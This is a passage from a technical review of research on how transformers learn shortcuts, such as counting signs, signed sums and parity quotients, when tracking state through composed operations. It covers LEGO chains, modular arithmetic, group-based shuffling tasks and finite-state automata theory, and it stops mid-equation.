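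Replacing the equals and minus signs with arbitrary tokens did not reduce the benefit, so it doesn't come from knowing what the symbols mean. The second remedy, *mimicking*, briefly trains two heads in each layer of a randomly initialized network to produce those attention patterns on random strings, using no real text. These networks also seemed to avoid the shortcut, which confirms that the attention patterns matter. Zhang and colleagues speculate that a text-trained BERT has already solved the whole chain by the time an untrained one would have found the shortcut.

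The evidence for the shortcut comes from the order in which the networks learned the variables. Branching chains and repeated clauses would be a more direct test, but Zhang and colleagues use them only to argue that the shortcut is fragile. They also found that a 12-layer BERT pretrained on text, after learning from the first 14 variables of 20-variable chains, predicted the remaining six well. It can't have resolved one variable per layer, because there were more variables than layers. So even good accuracy beyond the training range does not prove that a network follows the chain one step at a time.

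### A harder case to interpret

In *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026) trained BERT and ALBERT on three LEGO tasks in succession. The symbols stand for the six ways to place a triangle on its outline. Each task uses only two of these placements, and each clause either leaves the placement alone or applies a flip that switches it to the other. The tasks therefore have the same structure as the plus and minus signs, with different symbols each time.

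The networks trained on chains of four variables and were tested on chains of six. On the first task, both reached 100% on the fourth variable. ALBERT generalised to the fifth and sixth, but BERT stayed at about 50% on those, which is chance. ALBERT's accuracy improved as it moved to later tasks. BERT learned those tasks more slowly than ALBERT, and one of its four runs never learned them. Both networks almost completely forgot each task when they moved on to the next. In smaller versions, mixing in 1% of the old examples prevented most of this forgetting.

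Redman and colleagues attribute BERT's failures to a shortcut, mainly on the evidence of its attention patterns. They examined versions with six layers and one attention head per layer. In BERT's later layers, all positions attend mostly to one token in the first clause. In ALBERT, they attend mostly to the preceding clause, as expected if a loop resolves one variable after another. But attention patterns only show where information could come from, and the answer may not depend on it. Redman and colleagues did not intervene on these patterns, and they acknowledge that ALBERT's loop still needs a causal test.

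The scores are not evidence that BERT counted flips, either. A network that finds the variable appearing once and counts the flips would also get the last variable of a six-clause chain right, but BERT was at chance there. Perhaps its counting failed on longer chains, or it had learned some other rule that works only for four variables.

Another experiment used tasks that share a placement and tested the networks on chains that cross from one task to another. The small ALBERT reached 85% on the fifth variable when trained on all the combinations at once. Adding the combinations gradually worked about as well for ALBERT, but BERT did worse than when it was trained on them all at once. Redman and colleagues conclude that a shortcut from the first stage had become entrenched in BERT. This explanation fits the results, but the early training could also have held BERT back in some other way, and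 nobody has yet identified the shortcut.

### Subtracting a variable

Addition offers a similar shortcut. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained networks on problems such as

$$a = 6+2,\qquad b = a-3,\qquad c = 4+b,\qquad c = \,?$$

The network has to give the answer directly, without writing out any steps. Following the chain gives 8, then 5, then 9. Adding the signed numbers in any order also gives 9, as in $6+2-3+4 = 9$. A network that uses this sum can ignore the variables.

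If the middle step becomes $b = 3 - a$, the chain gives 8, then −5, then −1, which is 22 because all the arithmetic is modulo 23. Adding the signed numbers gives $6+2+3+4 = 15$, which is wrong because subtracting $a$ also subtracts the 6 and the 2. If the last step also becomes $c = 4 - b$, the 6 and the 2 change sign a second time, and the answer is $4-3+6+2 = 9$.

In general, each step after the first has the form $v_k = s_k v_{k-1} + m_k$, where $m_k$ is the number with its sign, and $s_k$ is −1 if the step subtracts the variable and 1 if it doesn't. Writing $m_1$ for the result of the first step, three steps give

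$$v_3 = m_3 + s_3 m_2 + s_3 s_2 m_1.$$

If every $s_k$ is 1, this is the plain sum. Otherwise, a number changes sign once for every subtracted variable that comes after it in the chain, so the network has to use the order of the steps.

#### Fixed and shuffled steps

Lin and colleagues trained a 12-layer version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model design, from scratch on problems of one to five steps. When the steps were always in order, the model scored 100% on new problems of the same lengths, 99% on six-step problems and almost 90% on seven-step problems.

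This network did solve the problems step by step. Lin and colleagues replaced some of its activations with those from a slightly different problem (*activation patching*) and measured the effect on the answer. The information moved forward one step at a time, and deeper into the network as it went. If the other problem had different numbers but the same intermediate result, patching had little effect from that point on. When the researchers limited attention to the current step, the network could no longer solve the problems, but it quickly recovered once attention could also reach the previous step.

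Even so, the fixed order makes the task easier than it looks. Lin and colleagues point out that the network does not have to track variable names, because the variable in each step always comes from the step before. Shuffling the steps removes this convenience. The next table gives accuracy when the steps are shuffled in both training and testing. Chance is about 4%.

| Steps | No subtracted variable | One | Two | Three | Four |
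|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 100% | 73% | 26% | – | – |
| Four | 100% | 23% | 8% | 8% | – |
| Five | 90% | 9% | 3% | 2% | 2% |

The network trained on ordered steps shows hardly any such decline, even on seven-step problems, so subtracting a variable isn't too hard in itself. It also makes little difference whether the test steps are in forward, reverse or random order, as one would expect from a network that adds up signed numbers.

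Patching gives more direct evidence. In a larger network that Lin and colleagues trained on shuffled problems, replacing the activations at a variable changed the answer when a step subtracted that variable. When no step did, only the activations at the numbers and at the output position affected the answer.

However, the signed sum is unreliable even on the training data. Each step after the first has a one-in-four chance of subtracting its variable, so only $0.75^4 = 32\%$ of five-step problems contain no subtracted variable. The signed sum is wrong on about two-thirds of five-step problems, which makes it a correlated feature.

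The shares also explain the overall scores. Of four-step problems, 42% have no subtracted variable, 42% have one, and the rest have two or three. Weighting the table's accuracies by these shares gives 53%, which matches the overall accuracy Lin and colleagues report for shuffled four-step problems. Problems that the signed sum solves contribute 42 of those 53 points.

#### How much scale helps

These networks sometimes do more than compute the plain sum. Even the small network solved 73% of three-step problems with one subtracted variable, where the sum would almost always fail. A network twice as deep did far better. It started from GPT-2's trained parameters and saw ten times as many different five-step problems as the enlarged data set for the other lengths contained. On shuffled five-step problems, its accuracy was 100% with zero or one subtracted variable, 95% with two, 81% with three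 and 44% with four.

Lin and colleagues still conclude that such a network cannot genuinely track variables. That seems too strong for a network that gets 95% of problems right when two variables change the signs of other terms. A more modest conclusion is that it learned the common cases first. Only one five-step problem in 256 subtracts all four variables, so the training set contained few examples of the case the network handled worst.

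#### Large language models

Lin and colleagues also tested four large language models from 2024 on three-step problems and told them to answer immediately. The intermediate results stayed between 0 and 22, so the models did not need modular arithmetic. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% without subtracted variables to about 30% with two. Accuracy also fell sharply for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The pattern was similar when the problems were written as questions about apples. With the steps in order, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on these word problems fell from 98% to 35%.

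GPT-4o did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. If it had worked through every problem step by step, the longer ones should have been harder. This result fits the signed-sum explanation, but subtracting a variable may simply be a harder operation. For these models, there was no comparison network trained on ordered steps to rule that out.

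These models are old, and newer ones can do more without written steps. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of such tasks by how long they take people, and finds that the length models can manage doubles every 246 to 387 days, depending on the kind of question. Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* describes a larger jump. One question leads from a flag to a country, its national drink, the grain in that drink, and finally a physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain. Without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 20.

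Subramani's questions chain facts together, so they have no terms that could be added in a different order. The results show that Astra can take several steps internally, but not whether it would do so when it could use a signed sum instead. Repeating Lin and colleagues' three-step test on current models would answer that question and take few resources.

### Symbols that change meaning

In LEGO and the arithmetic problems, a plus sign always means the same thing. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 16 letters, and its generator gives them new meanings in every sequence. The networks read lists of facts such as $kc = f$, which means that combining $k$ with $c$ gives $f$, and can only work out what a letter does from the other facts.

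The facts come from *groups*. A group is a set of reversible operations in which doing any two in succession is equivalent to a single operation in the set. It includes an *identity*, the operation that changes nothing. Adding hours on a clock is a group whose operations commute, meaning their order does not matter. Todd and colleagues used *cyclic* groups like this one, with 3 to 10 elements, along with *dihedral* groups, which consist of the rotations and reflections of a triangle, square or pentagon and in which the order usually matters. A sequence holds 200 facts and may mix several groups that use different letters.

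#### How far copying goes

If $kc = f$ has already appeared, a network can answer $kc$ by copying. If only $ck = f$ has appeared, it can copy that answer as long as $c$ and $k$ commute. Todd and colleagues call this *commutative copying*, and they consider three other methods:

- *Identity recognition*: if $dc = c$, then $d$ is the identity, so $dp = p$.
- *Cancellation*: combining $k$ with different letters always gives different results. In a group with three letters, $k$, $m$ and $t$, the facts $kt = k$ and $km = t$ leave only $m$ as the answer to $kk$.
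- *Association*: if $gh = y$, then $xy$ is the same as $xg$ followed by $h$, so the facts $xg = f$ and $fh = z$ give $xy = z$.

Todd and colleagues wrote a program for each method and ran the programs in a fixed order, each on the cases the earlier ones had left unsolved. They did this for ordinary sequences and for *held-out* sequences, in which neither the final fact nor its reverse occurs earlier. More answers become available as the number of facts increases, so the figures are areas under the curve, which in effect average over different numbers of facts.

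| Method | Ordinary sequences | Held-out sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 67.9% | none |
| Commutative copying | 12.1% | none |
| Identity recognition | 4.2% | 28.7% |
| Cancellation | 2.7% | 39.1% |
| Association | 3.6% | 16.9% |
| The network's accuracy | 92.4% | 87.3% |

The rows for the five methods show which cases each method could solve, but not which methods the network used. They also depend on the order of the programs, because a case that both copying and identity recognition can solve counts as copying. On ordinary sequences, the two forms of copying cover 80%, so most of the network's score could come from looking up old answers. The score would be even less informative on longer sequences, because about 45% of the final facts can be copied after 50 facts, but about 90% after 200.

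The network must have learned methods other than copying, since it scored 87.3% on held-out sequences that copying cannot solve. Further tests, each built so that one method works, show which others it learned. With 50 facts, it scored 99% where identity recognition works and 97% where cancellation works, but only 60% where it needed association. It also generalised to groups with eight elements that were absent from training. On *quasigroups*, where cancellation is valid but association may not be, its held-out accuracy never passed 50% overall, but it reached 100% on the cases that cancellation alone can solve.

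#### A head that copies blindly

One attention head does most of the copying. When Todd and colleagues moved its activations from a sequence with a copyable answer into one without, the probability of that answer rose by 0.91 on average. No other head had an effect above 0.08. The same head also handles reversed facts, with an effect of 0.48, but an exact match takes precedence when there is one.

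The head favours the reversed answer whether or not the letters commute. In dihedral groups, when only the reversed fact was available, it favoured the letter it attended to 97% of the time, but that letter was the right answer in 32.5% of cases. Counting the pairs that commute gives similar numbers. The six symmetries of a triangle form 30 ordered pairs of different elements, and only 12 of these commute, mostly because one of the two elements is the identity. Copying the reversed answer is therefore right for 40% of the pairs. For a pentagon, it is right for a third. The 97% and 32.5% figures are for a single head, and other heads also influence the network's answer.

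#### Why copying did not take over

During training, the network learned to copy exact facts first and reversed ones soon after. It then learned identity recognition and cancellation together, and association last. Copying didn't stop the network from learning other methods, probably because it often gives no answer. Early in a sequence there are few facts to copy, so the network keeps making errors that only another method can correct.

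Facts repeat more often in sequences with a single group. Networks trained only on these sequences reached a lower training error but were the slowest to generalise to the held-out cases. Mixing more groups into each sequence raised the training error but improved held-out accuracy, so choosing the data by training error alone would have been a mistake.

### When the order matters

In all three tasks, the network can ignore order. It can count the signs in LEGO, treat the terms in an arithmetic problem as an unordered collection, and treat the two letters in a fact as an unordered pair. This approach fails when the operations do not commute.

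Three cards start in the order A, B, C. Swapping the first two and then the last two gives B, A, C and then B, C, A. Doing the swaps in the opposite order gives A, C, B and then C, A, B. Both sequences contain the same two swaps, so the number of times each swap occurs cannot determine the result.

When three objects are rearranged by swapping two at a time, an even number of swaps always leads to one of three arrangements, and an odd number to one of the other three. A network that only counts swaps can therefore narrow six answers to three and guess correctly a third of the time instead of a sixth. A designer who uses this non-commutative task should treat one third as the baseline, since a network can reach it without knowing the order of the swaps.

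The problem with subtracted variables has the same source. Steps that add or subtract a number commute with each other, but a step such as $x \to 4 - x$ does not commute with them. Adding 3 before this step gives $1 - x$, while adding 3 after it gives $7 - x$. Modulo 23, these two kinds of step are exactly the rotations and reflections of a regular 23-sided polygon. Moving a variable to the other side of a minus sign can therefore turn a commutative task into a non-commutative one, even though the written problem looks almost the same.

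Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of LEGO based on the symmetries of a triangle, where no shortcut like counting minus signs gives the full answer. Networks with random starting parameters struggled to fit even the training data. Text-trained networks did better, and networks that used mimicking did as well as those or better, but none could reliably predict more than one variable beyond the training range. Removing the shortcut made the task harder, and the networks still did not learn to follow the chain. Even a network that solved this version would not need to take one step at a time, because it could combine neighbouring operations in pairs without changing their order.

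## Finite-state tasks and shallow computation

Combining neighbouring operations in pairs works for every *finite-state task*. In such a task, each input symbol moves a system among finitely many states, and the network has to report the state after every symbol. Parity has two states, "even" and "odd". Shuffling three cards has six, one for each order. A Rubik's Cube has many more states, but still finitely many.

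The obvious method applies the symbols one at a time, so a string of length $T$ takes $T$ sequential steps. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, use "shortcut" for a solution that gives the correct state for every string while its depth grows more slowly than $T$. For even pairs, comparing the first and last letters is such a shortcut. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) stress on a web page about the work that these shortcuts are desirable because they save time. However, trained networks often learn only part of a shortcut, and what they learn can be wrong on strings that are rare in training.

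Limiting a network's depth restricts what it can compute very little unless its width is also limited. A very shallow network could store the answer for every possible string, but for 100-bit strings it would need $2^{100}$ entries. Liu and colleagues therefore look for solutions whose width grows at most polynomially with the length of the string.

### Combining steps in pairs

Each symbol acts as a function on the states. In parity, 0 means "keep the state" and 1 means "flip it". Two functions in a row make another function, so two flips amount to a keep. The grouping does not affect the result, and a network can therefore combine all neighbouring pairs at the same time. For the string 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0:

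| Round | Functions |
|---|---|
| Start | flip, flip, keep, flip, flip, keep, flip, keep |
| 1 | keep, flip, flip, flip |
| 2 | flip, keep |
| 3 | flip |

The whole string amounts to one flip, so its parity is odd. Eight symbols take three rounds, 100 take seven, and a million take 20.

The network must output the state at every position, so the scheme needs a small change. In layer $l$, each position combines its own function with the one stored $2^{l-1}$ places back. After $l$ layers, each position holds the combined effect of the last $2^l$ symbols. One attention head fetches the position's own function and another fetches the earlier one. The separate calculation at each position then composes the two, using roughly $|Q|^2$ units for a system with $|Q|$ states.

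This gives Liu and colleagues' first theorem, that a transformer with $\lceil \log_2 T \rceil$ layers can solve any finite-state task at length $T$. The symbols stay in order, so the operations need not commute. They also need not be reversible; for example, "flip, then set to 0" composes to "set to 0".

Combining more than two functions at once would save layers, but the width needed grows exponentially with the number combined.

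### Counters and memories

Parity needs only one layer. If a position attends equally to itself and everything before it, it gets the average of the bits, which is the number of 1s divided by the number of positions. The MLP then looks up whether the number of 1s is odd or even. In Liu and colleagues' construction, an extra token at the start takes enough attention to make the result the number of 1s divided by $2T$ at every position, so the same lookup table works at all of them. The table requires about four ordinary units per possible count. Units with a sine-wave response would make it unnecessary, but standard transformers don't have them.

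Card shuffles don't commute, so a single count isn't enough to track them, but a network can still track three cards with two counters. Every shuffle of three cards is a combination of two moves: *rotate*, which puts the front card at the back, and *swap*, which exchanges the last two cards.

Read in a circle, ABC, BCA and CAB run in alphabetical order, while ACB, CBA and BAC run backwards. A swap keeps the front card and reverses the direction. A rotation keeps the direction and moves the next card to the front, which is the next letter if the direction is forwards and the previous letter if it is backwards. The parity of the number of swaps therefore determines the direction, and the front card is determined by a sum modulo 3 in which each rotation counts $+1$ after an even number of swaps and $-1$ after an odd number.

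For example, suppose the cards start as ABC and the moves are rotate, swap, rotate, rotate, swap. The two swaps leave the direction forwards. The rotations contribute $+1 - 1 - 1 = -1$, which moves the front card from A back to C, so the result is CAB. Making the moves one by one gives the same order (BCA, BAC, ACB, CBA, CAB).

A network can count the swaps at every position in one layer, attach the signs, and then add up the rotations. It needs the same number of layers for five moves as for five million. Liu and colleagues give a similar example, in which a car on a circular road with four stations can drive to the next station or make a U-turn.

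A group is *solvable* if it breaks down into commutative layers in this way, where the network uses each layer's result to interpret the inputs to the next. The 24 shuffles of four cards also form a solvable group, which breaks down into a two-way counter, a three-way counter and two more two-way counters.

Operations that erase information need one more component, a *memory* that each symbol either overwrites or leaves alone. A single attention head can implement this memory by attending only to the most recent symbol that overwrote it. A 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes shows that simple groups and such memories are enough to build any finite-state system, with information flowing in only one direction. If the system is solvable, the groups are all counters modulo a prime.

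From this, Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can solve any solvable finite-state task at a depth that does not depend on string length. The depth bound grows with the number of states $|Q|$, as $|Q|^2 \log |Q|$, and the width can grow exponentially in $|Q|$ or faster. For the 24 arrangements of four cards, $|Q|^2 \log_2 |Q|$ is above 2,600. Combining steps in pairs takes seven layers at length 100, so the guarantee matters mainly for very long strings or very small systems. It also does not provide a way to find the decomposition.

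### Why five cards are different

Five cards lie in the order ABCDE. Let $x$ be the move that sends the card in place 1 to place 2, the card in place 2 to place 3 and the card in place 3 to place 1. Let $y$ do the same with places 3, 4 and 5. Applying $x$, applying $y$, undoing $x$ and then undoing $y$ takes the cards through CABDE, CAEBD and AECBD to AEBDC.

The moves leave three cards changed in a cycle. Any count that ignores order would miss this, because each move cancels with its reversal and the total is the same as if no moves had been made.

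With three cards, a count leaves only a rotation undetermined, and a second counter can track it because rotations commute. With five cards, the undetermined part is a three-card cycle of the same kind as $x$ and $y$, so a second counter would also fail to track it. The even permutations of five objects therefore cannot be broken down into commutative layers. These 60 permutations form the smallest non-solvable group.

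The same trick lets such a group carry out arbitrary logic. If we replace $x$ with "do nothing", only $y$ followed by its reversal remains, and the cards return to their places. The same happens if we replace $y$. So the cards move only if both $x$ and $y$ are present, which makes the sequence an AND gate. By nesting such sequences, David Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹.

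*NC¹* contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve when each gate reads a fixed number of inputs and the depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. *TC⁰* contains those that circuits of polynomial size and fixed depth can solve with gates that can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, but nobody has proved that the two classes differ. A fixed-depth transformer of polynomial width, using $O(\log T)$ digits, stays within TC⁰. If such a transformer could track five objects at every input length, the two classes would be equal. Most researchers expect the classes to differ, but *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) still describes the five-object problem as only believed to lie outside TC⁰.

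### What training finds at length 100

Liu and colleagues tested whether training finds such solutions by training transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 finite-state tasks. The inputs were random strings of 100 symbols, and the target at each position was the correct state. For every task, there was at least one depth at which the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new strings. Accuracy here is the share of positions where the network predicts the correct state, so a network at 99% averages one mistake per string.

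Since pairwise composition takes seven layers at this length, the next table compares networks with seven and 13 layers. An even shuffle is one that an even number of swaps can produce.

| Task | Solvable? | Best, 7 layers | Median, 7 layers | Best, 13 layers | Median, 13 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | yes | 100% | 84.8% | 100% | 90.4% |
| Three cards | yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
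| Four cards, even shuffles | yes | 90.9% | 60.0% | 99.7% | 88.2% |
| Four cards, all shuffles | yes | 50.8% | 36.6% | 99.9% | 91.0% |
| Five cards, even shuffles | no | 100% | 77.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Five cards, all shuffles | no | 32.8% | 29.4% | 99.3% | 91.2% |

Solvability does not predict these scores well. Networks learned the even shuffles of five cards with seven layers but needed 13 for all shuffles of four cards, although only the four-card group is solvable. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger groups provide more informative training targets. The inputs also differ, with three possible moves in the five-card task and eight in the four-card one. The theorem about fixed depth concerns strings that grow without limit, so a test at length 100 with up to 16 layers can neither support nor contradict it.

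The gap between the best and median runs suggests that these networks are limited by the difficulty of finding a solution in training, not by their depth. One layer is enough for parity in theory, but the typical seven-layer run reached only 84.8% accuracy, and some runs lost accuracy as training went on.

Liu and colleagues did not generally determine which solution a network had learned. One exception is a task in which a marker moves left or right along a line with a wall at each end. The order of moves matters because a move into a wall has no effect. Starting from the leftmost place, place 1, left-left-right-right ends at place 3, while left-right-left-right ends at place 2. Some attention heads in the trained networks concentrated on the last moment when the marker was at a wall. The network then only has to add up the later moves, as long as none of them runs into a wall. This pattern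 helped them find a proof that two layers are enough for a line of any length, if the network can also take maxima. The general theory suggests a depth that grows with the length of the line.

### A lookup table with missing entries

The one-layer solution for parity depends on a table that converts counts into "odd" or "even". A network has to learn that table from examples, and some counts almost never occur. With 100 fair bits, the average number of 1s is 50 and the standard deviation is 5.

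| Number of 1s | Probability | Expected in a million strings |
|---|---|---|
| 40 or fewer, or 60 or more | 5.7% | 57,000 |
| 30 or fewer, or 70 or more | 0.0079% | 79 |
| 25 or fewer, or 75 or more | 0.000056% | 0.6 |
| 20 or fewer, or 80 or more | 0.00000011% | 0.001 |

Suppose a network's final answer is right for counts of ones from 26 to 74 and wrong for all others. On strings from the training distribution, it scores 99.99994%. Now let each bit be 1 with probability 0.75. More than half of the strings then have at least 75 ones, and the network gets all of those wrong. The network still computes the same function, but its error rate has risen from about one in 1.8 million to over one half.

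Counting and looking up the answer in a table is correct on every input only if the table is complete. With a partial table, this shallow equivalent becomes a shortcut that agrees with the target on nearly all inputs but is wrong on the rest.

Liu and colleagues tested this with strings of 40 bits. They trained transformers on fair bits, then tested them on strings where the probability of a 1 ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. Accuracy fell sharply as the probability moved away from one half. An LSTM, a common recurrent design, made no mistakes at any setting. At a probability of 0.95, a typical string has 38 ones, and a fair generator produces 38 or more about once in 1.3 billion strings.

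They also measured accuracy separately for each number of 1s and found that it dropped on both sides of the expected 20. It was worse for low counts than for high ones, even though low counts appear near the start of every training string. They rarely appear near the end, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned to link counts to positions. When they shifted the position numbers by a random amount during training, accuracy on low counts improved a lot. These results are consistent with a network that counts the 1s and looks up the answer in a table, although they did not examine the table itself.

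Longer strings cause the same problem. A string of 128 fair random bits has about 64 ones, more than any 40-bit training string can have. The transformers' accuracy dropped sharply beyond the training length, while the LSTM again stayed perfect. Shifting the positions in training helped, as did removing position information, but neither made the transformers perfect.

#### Writing down the steps

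The transformers did match the LSTM when Liu and colleagues had them write down the state after each symbol, a form of chain of thought that they call a *scratchpad*, and added a *recency bias*, which makes attention favour nearby tokens. The scratchpad alone didn't improve accuracy on longer strings, since a network can still count the 1s instead of using the states it has written. With both changes, the network updates the last state one symbol at a time, using updates that occurred many times in training. But this takes $T$ steps, so the transformer loses its gain in speed.

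Transformers with long chains of thought still have trouble with inputs longer than those they were trained on. Kraus and colleagues trained them on parity with sequences of up to 30 symbols and found that an ordinary chain of running results failed on sequences up to twice as long. A different format worked, in which the network alternates "even" and "odd", starting with "even", until it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input. For 1101, it writes four words, and the last one, "odd", is the answer. The network only has to compare two counts, so it doesn't need to store which numbers are odd and which are even.

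For shuffles of five objects, Kraus and colleagues added *signposts*, unique tokens that mark places in the sequence. Networks could then handle sequences 1.7 times as long as those in training, and writing down changes as well as signposts improved the results further. The researchers also proved that, in an idealised model of learning, a chain of thought with a fixed vocabulary generalises reliably to longer inputs only for problems in TC⁰. This limit disappears if the vocabulary of signposts can grow with the input. Task designers therefore can't assume that a network given a chain of steps will follow them at every length, because the format also matters.

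### Even and odd permutations

A network can also learn a correct rule that only partly determines the answer, as counting swaps does for three cards. To find the parity of a long sequence of shuffles, a network only needs to count the odd ones. With five cards, knowing the parity narrows 120 possible arrangements to 60. Parity alone leaves the answer much too uncertain to be a shortcut, but it is a convenient first step.

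In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia language models to track three or five objects through 100 shuffles. Each network learned one of two methods. Some combined shuffles in pairs, covering twice as many in each successive layer. Others computed the parity of the result in their early layers and the rest of the result by a similar pairwise procedure.

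Several measurements distinguish the two kinds of network. In some parity networks, attention heads put almost all their weight on odd shuffles. The strongest such head for three cards favoured odd shuffles at 90% of the sequence lengths that Li and colleagues tested, compared with 3% for the strongest head in a network of the other kind. A simple classifier applied to the early layers of a parity network gave the correct arrangement of three cards a probability of about one third, as expected from knowing only the parity. Parity networks also learned to get the parity right over all 100 positions before they learned the full arrangement, while the other networks improved at both together.

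For three cards, the two counters above solve the task with a fixed number of layers. Li and colleagues found no network that used this solution, and none that applied the shuffles one at a time. Their tests can rule out a method more easily than confirm one, so the networks may not match either description exactly. Still, training seems to lead to pairwise composition even when a shallower solution is available.

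The networks that did not use parity generally handled longer sequences better and reached a lower training error sooner. In the networks that used parity, the parity stayed correct on longer sequences than the full arrangement did. The comparison shows a correlation between using parity and performing worse, but it does not establish that the early focus on parity is the cause.

The method a model learned depended partly on luck, since the order of the training data alone could change it. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the methods. Pythia models mostly used pure pairwise composition if they had been pretrained on text and the parity method if they started from random parameters, and their size made little difference. Li and colleagues could also steer models toward the parity method by training them on parity first, or toward pure pairwise composition by training them first on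 artificial documents with different mixes of symbols. Starting with short sequences and gradually lengthening them had no clear effect.

#### Why parity tends to come first

*Sequential Group Composition*, from February 2026, gives a mathematical reason for networks to learn parity early. It analyses two-layer networks that start with very small parameters and receive all $k$ operations at once. These networks learn a group one *irreducible representation* at a time. A representation assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations, and it is irreducible if it does not split into smaller ones. The shuffles of three cards have three irreducible representations. One assigns 1 to every shuffle, another assigns $+1$ to even shuffles and $-1$ to odd ones, and the third assigns $2 \times 2$ matrices that rotate and reflect a triangle.

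The network next learns whichever remaining representation $\rho$ has the largest value of

$$\frac{\|\hat{x}[\rho]\|^{\,k+1}}{(C_\rho\, n_\rho)^{(k-1)/2}},$$

where $n_\rho$ is the size of its matrices, $\|\hat{x}[\rho]\|$ measures how strongly the input encoding expresses it, and $C_\rho$ is 1 for real representations and 2 for complex ones. If each operation has its own input unit, the encoding expresses all representations equally strongly. Parity then scores 1 and the triangle representation scores $2^{-(k-1)/2}$. That is 0.71 for two shuffles but only 0.04 for ten. The preference for parity therefore becomes stronger as the sequence gets longer.

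A two-layer network pays heavily for doing everything at once. The construction in the paper needs

$$(k+1)\,2^k \sum_\rho n_\rho^{\,k+1}$$

units, where the sum leaves out the representation that is always 1 and counts complex pairs once. For ten shuffles of three cards, this comes to about 23 million. The exponential growth is unavoidable in general for such networks. A recurrent network needs no extra width as $k$ grows, only $k$ steps, and a deeper network can combine the operations in pairs in about $\log_2 k$ layers. But the paper proves only that these efficient solutions exist, and leaves open when training would choose a fixed-depth one.

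### Which part of the answer networks track

Parity is the simplest case of a *quotient*, a simplified copy of a group that puts several states into one class. The class of a long sequence must follow from the classes of its parts. A less obvious example uses four cards, which can be divided into two pairs in three ways: AB with CD, AC with BD, and AD with BC. Every shuffle of the cards also shuffles these three divisions, so tracking the divisions instead of the cards reduces 24 states to six classes of four.

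Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained transformers to report the running result of 100 random operations, with every operation in the group equally likely. Beyond the first few positions, most of their four-layer networks knew the class and guessed among its members. The accuracy was therefore one divided by the size of the class:

| Task | Number of classes | States per class | Accuracy when the class is right |
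|---|---|---|---|
| Three cards | 2 | 3 | 33% |
| Four cards, even shuffles | 3 | 4 | 25% |
| Four cards, all shuffles | 2 | 12 | 8.3% |
| Five cards, all shuffles | 2 | 60 | 1.7% |

For even shuffles of four cards, one network predicted the right class 99.96% of the time and the right state 24.98% of the time. Even shuffles of five cards have no simplified copy to track, and the networks stayed at chance. With an eight-hour clock, whose operations commute, each class has one member, and the network scored 99.3%.

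The classes in the table contain exactly the information that survives when a network ignores order. Zhang and Li prove that a rule based only on how often each operation occurs can always identify the class and nothing finer (from the third position on). Such a rule may still do slightly better than guessing within the class, for instance when every operation happens to be "do nothing", but the advantage vanishes quickly. If a class has $f$ members, the best accuracy $C_t$ after $t$ operations satisfies

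$$0 \le C_t - \frac1f \le \left(1 - \frac1f\right)\sqrt{\frac{t+3}{2^{t+1}}}.$$

For all shuffles of four cards, that puts the limit between 8.3% and 9.1% after 17 operations. The trained networks stayed at about 8.3%, and reordering the earlier inputs barely changed their outputs. Together, these results are strong evidence that the networks were counting.

More training did not get the networks much further. After five million updates, one network could track four cards exactly for only nine positions, and beyond position 16 its predictions within the right class were no better than chance. Depth may be part of the reason, because four layers of pairwise composition reach back at most 16 symbols, and a network needs some other method for later positions. Liu and colleagues' best 13-layer run reached 99.9% on four cards, though with a smaller set of moves.

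Zhang and Li propose that another obstacle is that examples from the same class look alike to the network but have different correct answers, so their effects on the parameters largely cancel out. At position 40, the combined effect was only 0.8% to 3.3% of what it would be if all the examples changed the parameters in the same direction. However, changing the gradients directly did not extend the range over which the networks tracked the exact state, so it remains unclear whether the cancellation limits that range.

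The scores from *Sequential Group Composition* are also not enough to determine which part of a group a transformer learns. Zhang and Li combined three-card shuffles with an independent counter modulo 3 and matched the scores of the two parts. The transformers tracked the counter accurately but learned only the parity of the shuffles. However, some networks do go beyond counting. One three-layer network, given only odd shuffles of four cards, tracked the three ways of pairing the cards, which depends on the order of the shuffles.

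#### Following two cards out of five

Recurrent networks learned the full answer differently. On even shuffles of five cards, all six successful runs went through a stage of about 33% accuracy, in which the networks tracked the positions of only two cards. Those two positions leave three possible even arrangements of the other cards, so a guess among them is right about a third of the time. All six networks then reached nearly perfect tracking, although one later lost it.

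These 20 classes do not form a quotient, which may explain why the standard transformers in the study never learned such a rule. A network that reads one shuffle at a time can easily track two cards, because each shuffle determines where they go next. Combining summaries of two long stretches of shuffles is harder. If the first stretch moves a card to place 4, the network needs the second stretch's effect on place 4, and a summary that tracks only two starting places may not include it.

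In four of the recurrent networks, the average internal states for the 20 classes lay almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron, and a shuffle corresponded to a rotation of that solid. Copying the small part of the state that contained this pattern from one sequence into another usually made later answers follow the copied cards. One transformer also went through a stage of this kind of tracking on four cards, after Zhang and Li modified it to feed information from earlier positions back into the network, and they do not claim that transformers are incapable of it.

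## What a score measures when a shortcut exists

Zhang and Li could infer their transformers' method from the scores, but most shortcuts can't be detected this way because they give a definite, usually correct answer on every input.

Let $e$ be the share of test items in the disagreement set $D$. A network's total accuracy is then a weighted average,

$$A = (1-e)\,A_{\text{out}} + e\,A_{\text{in}},$$

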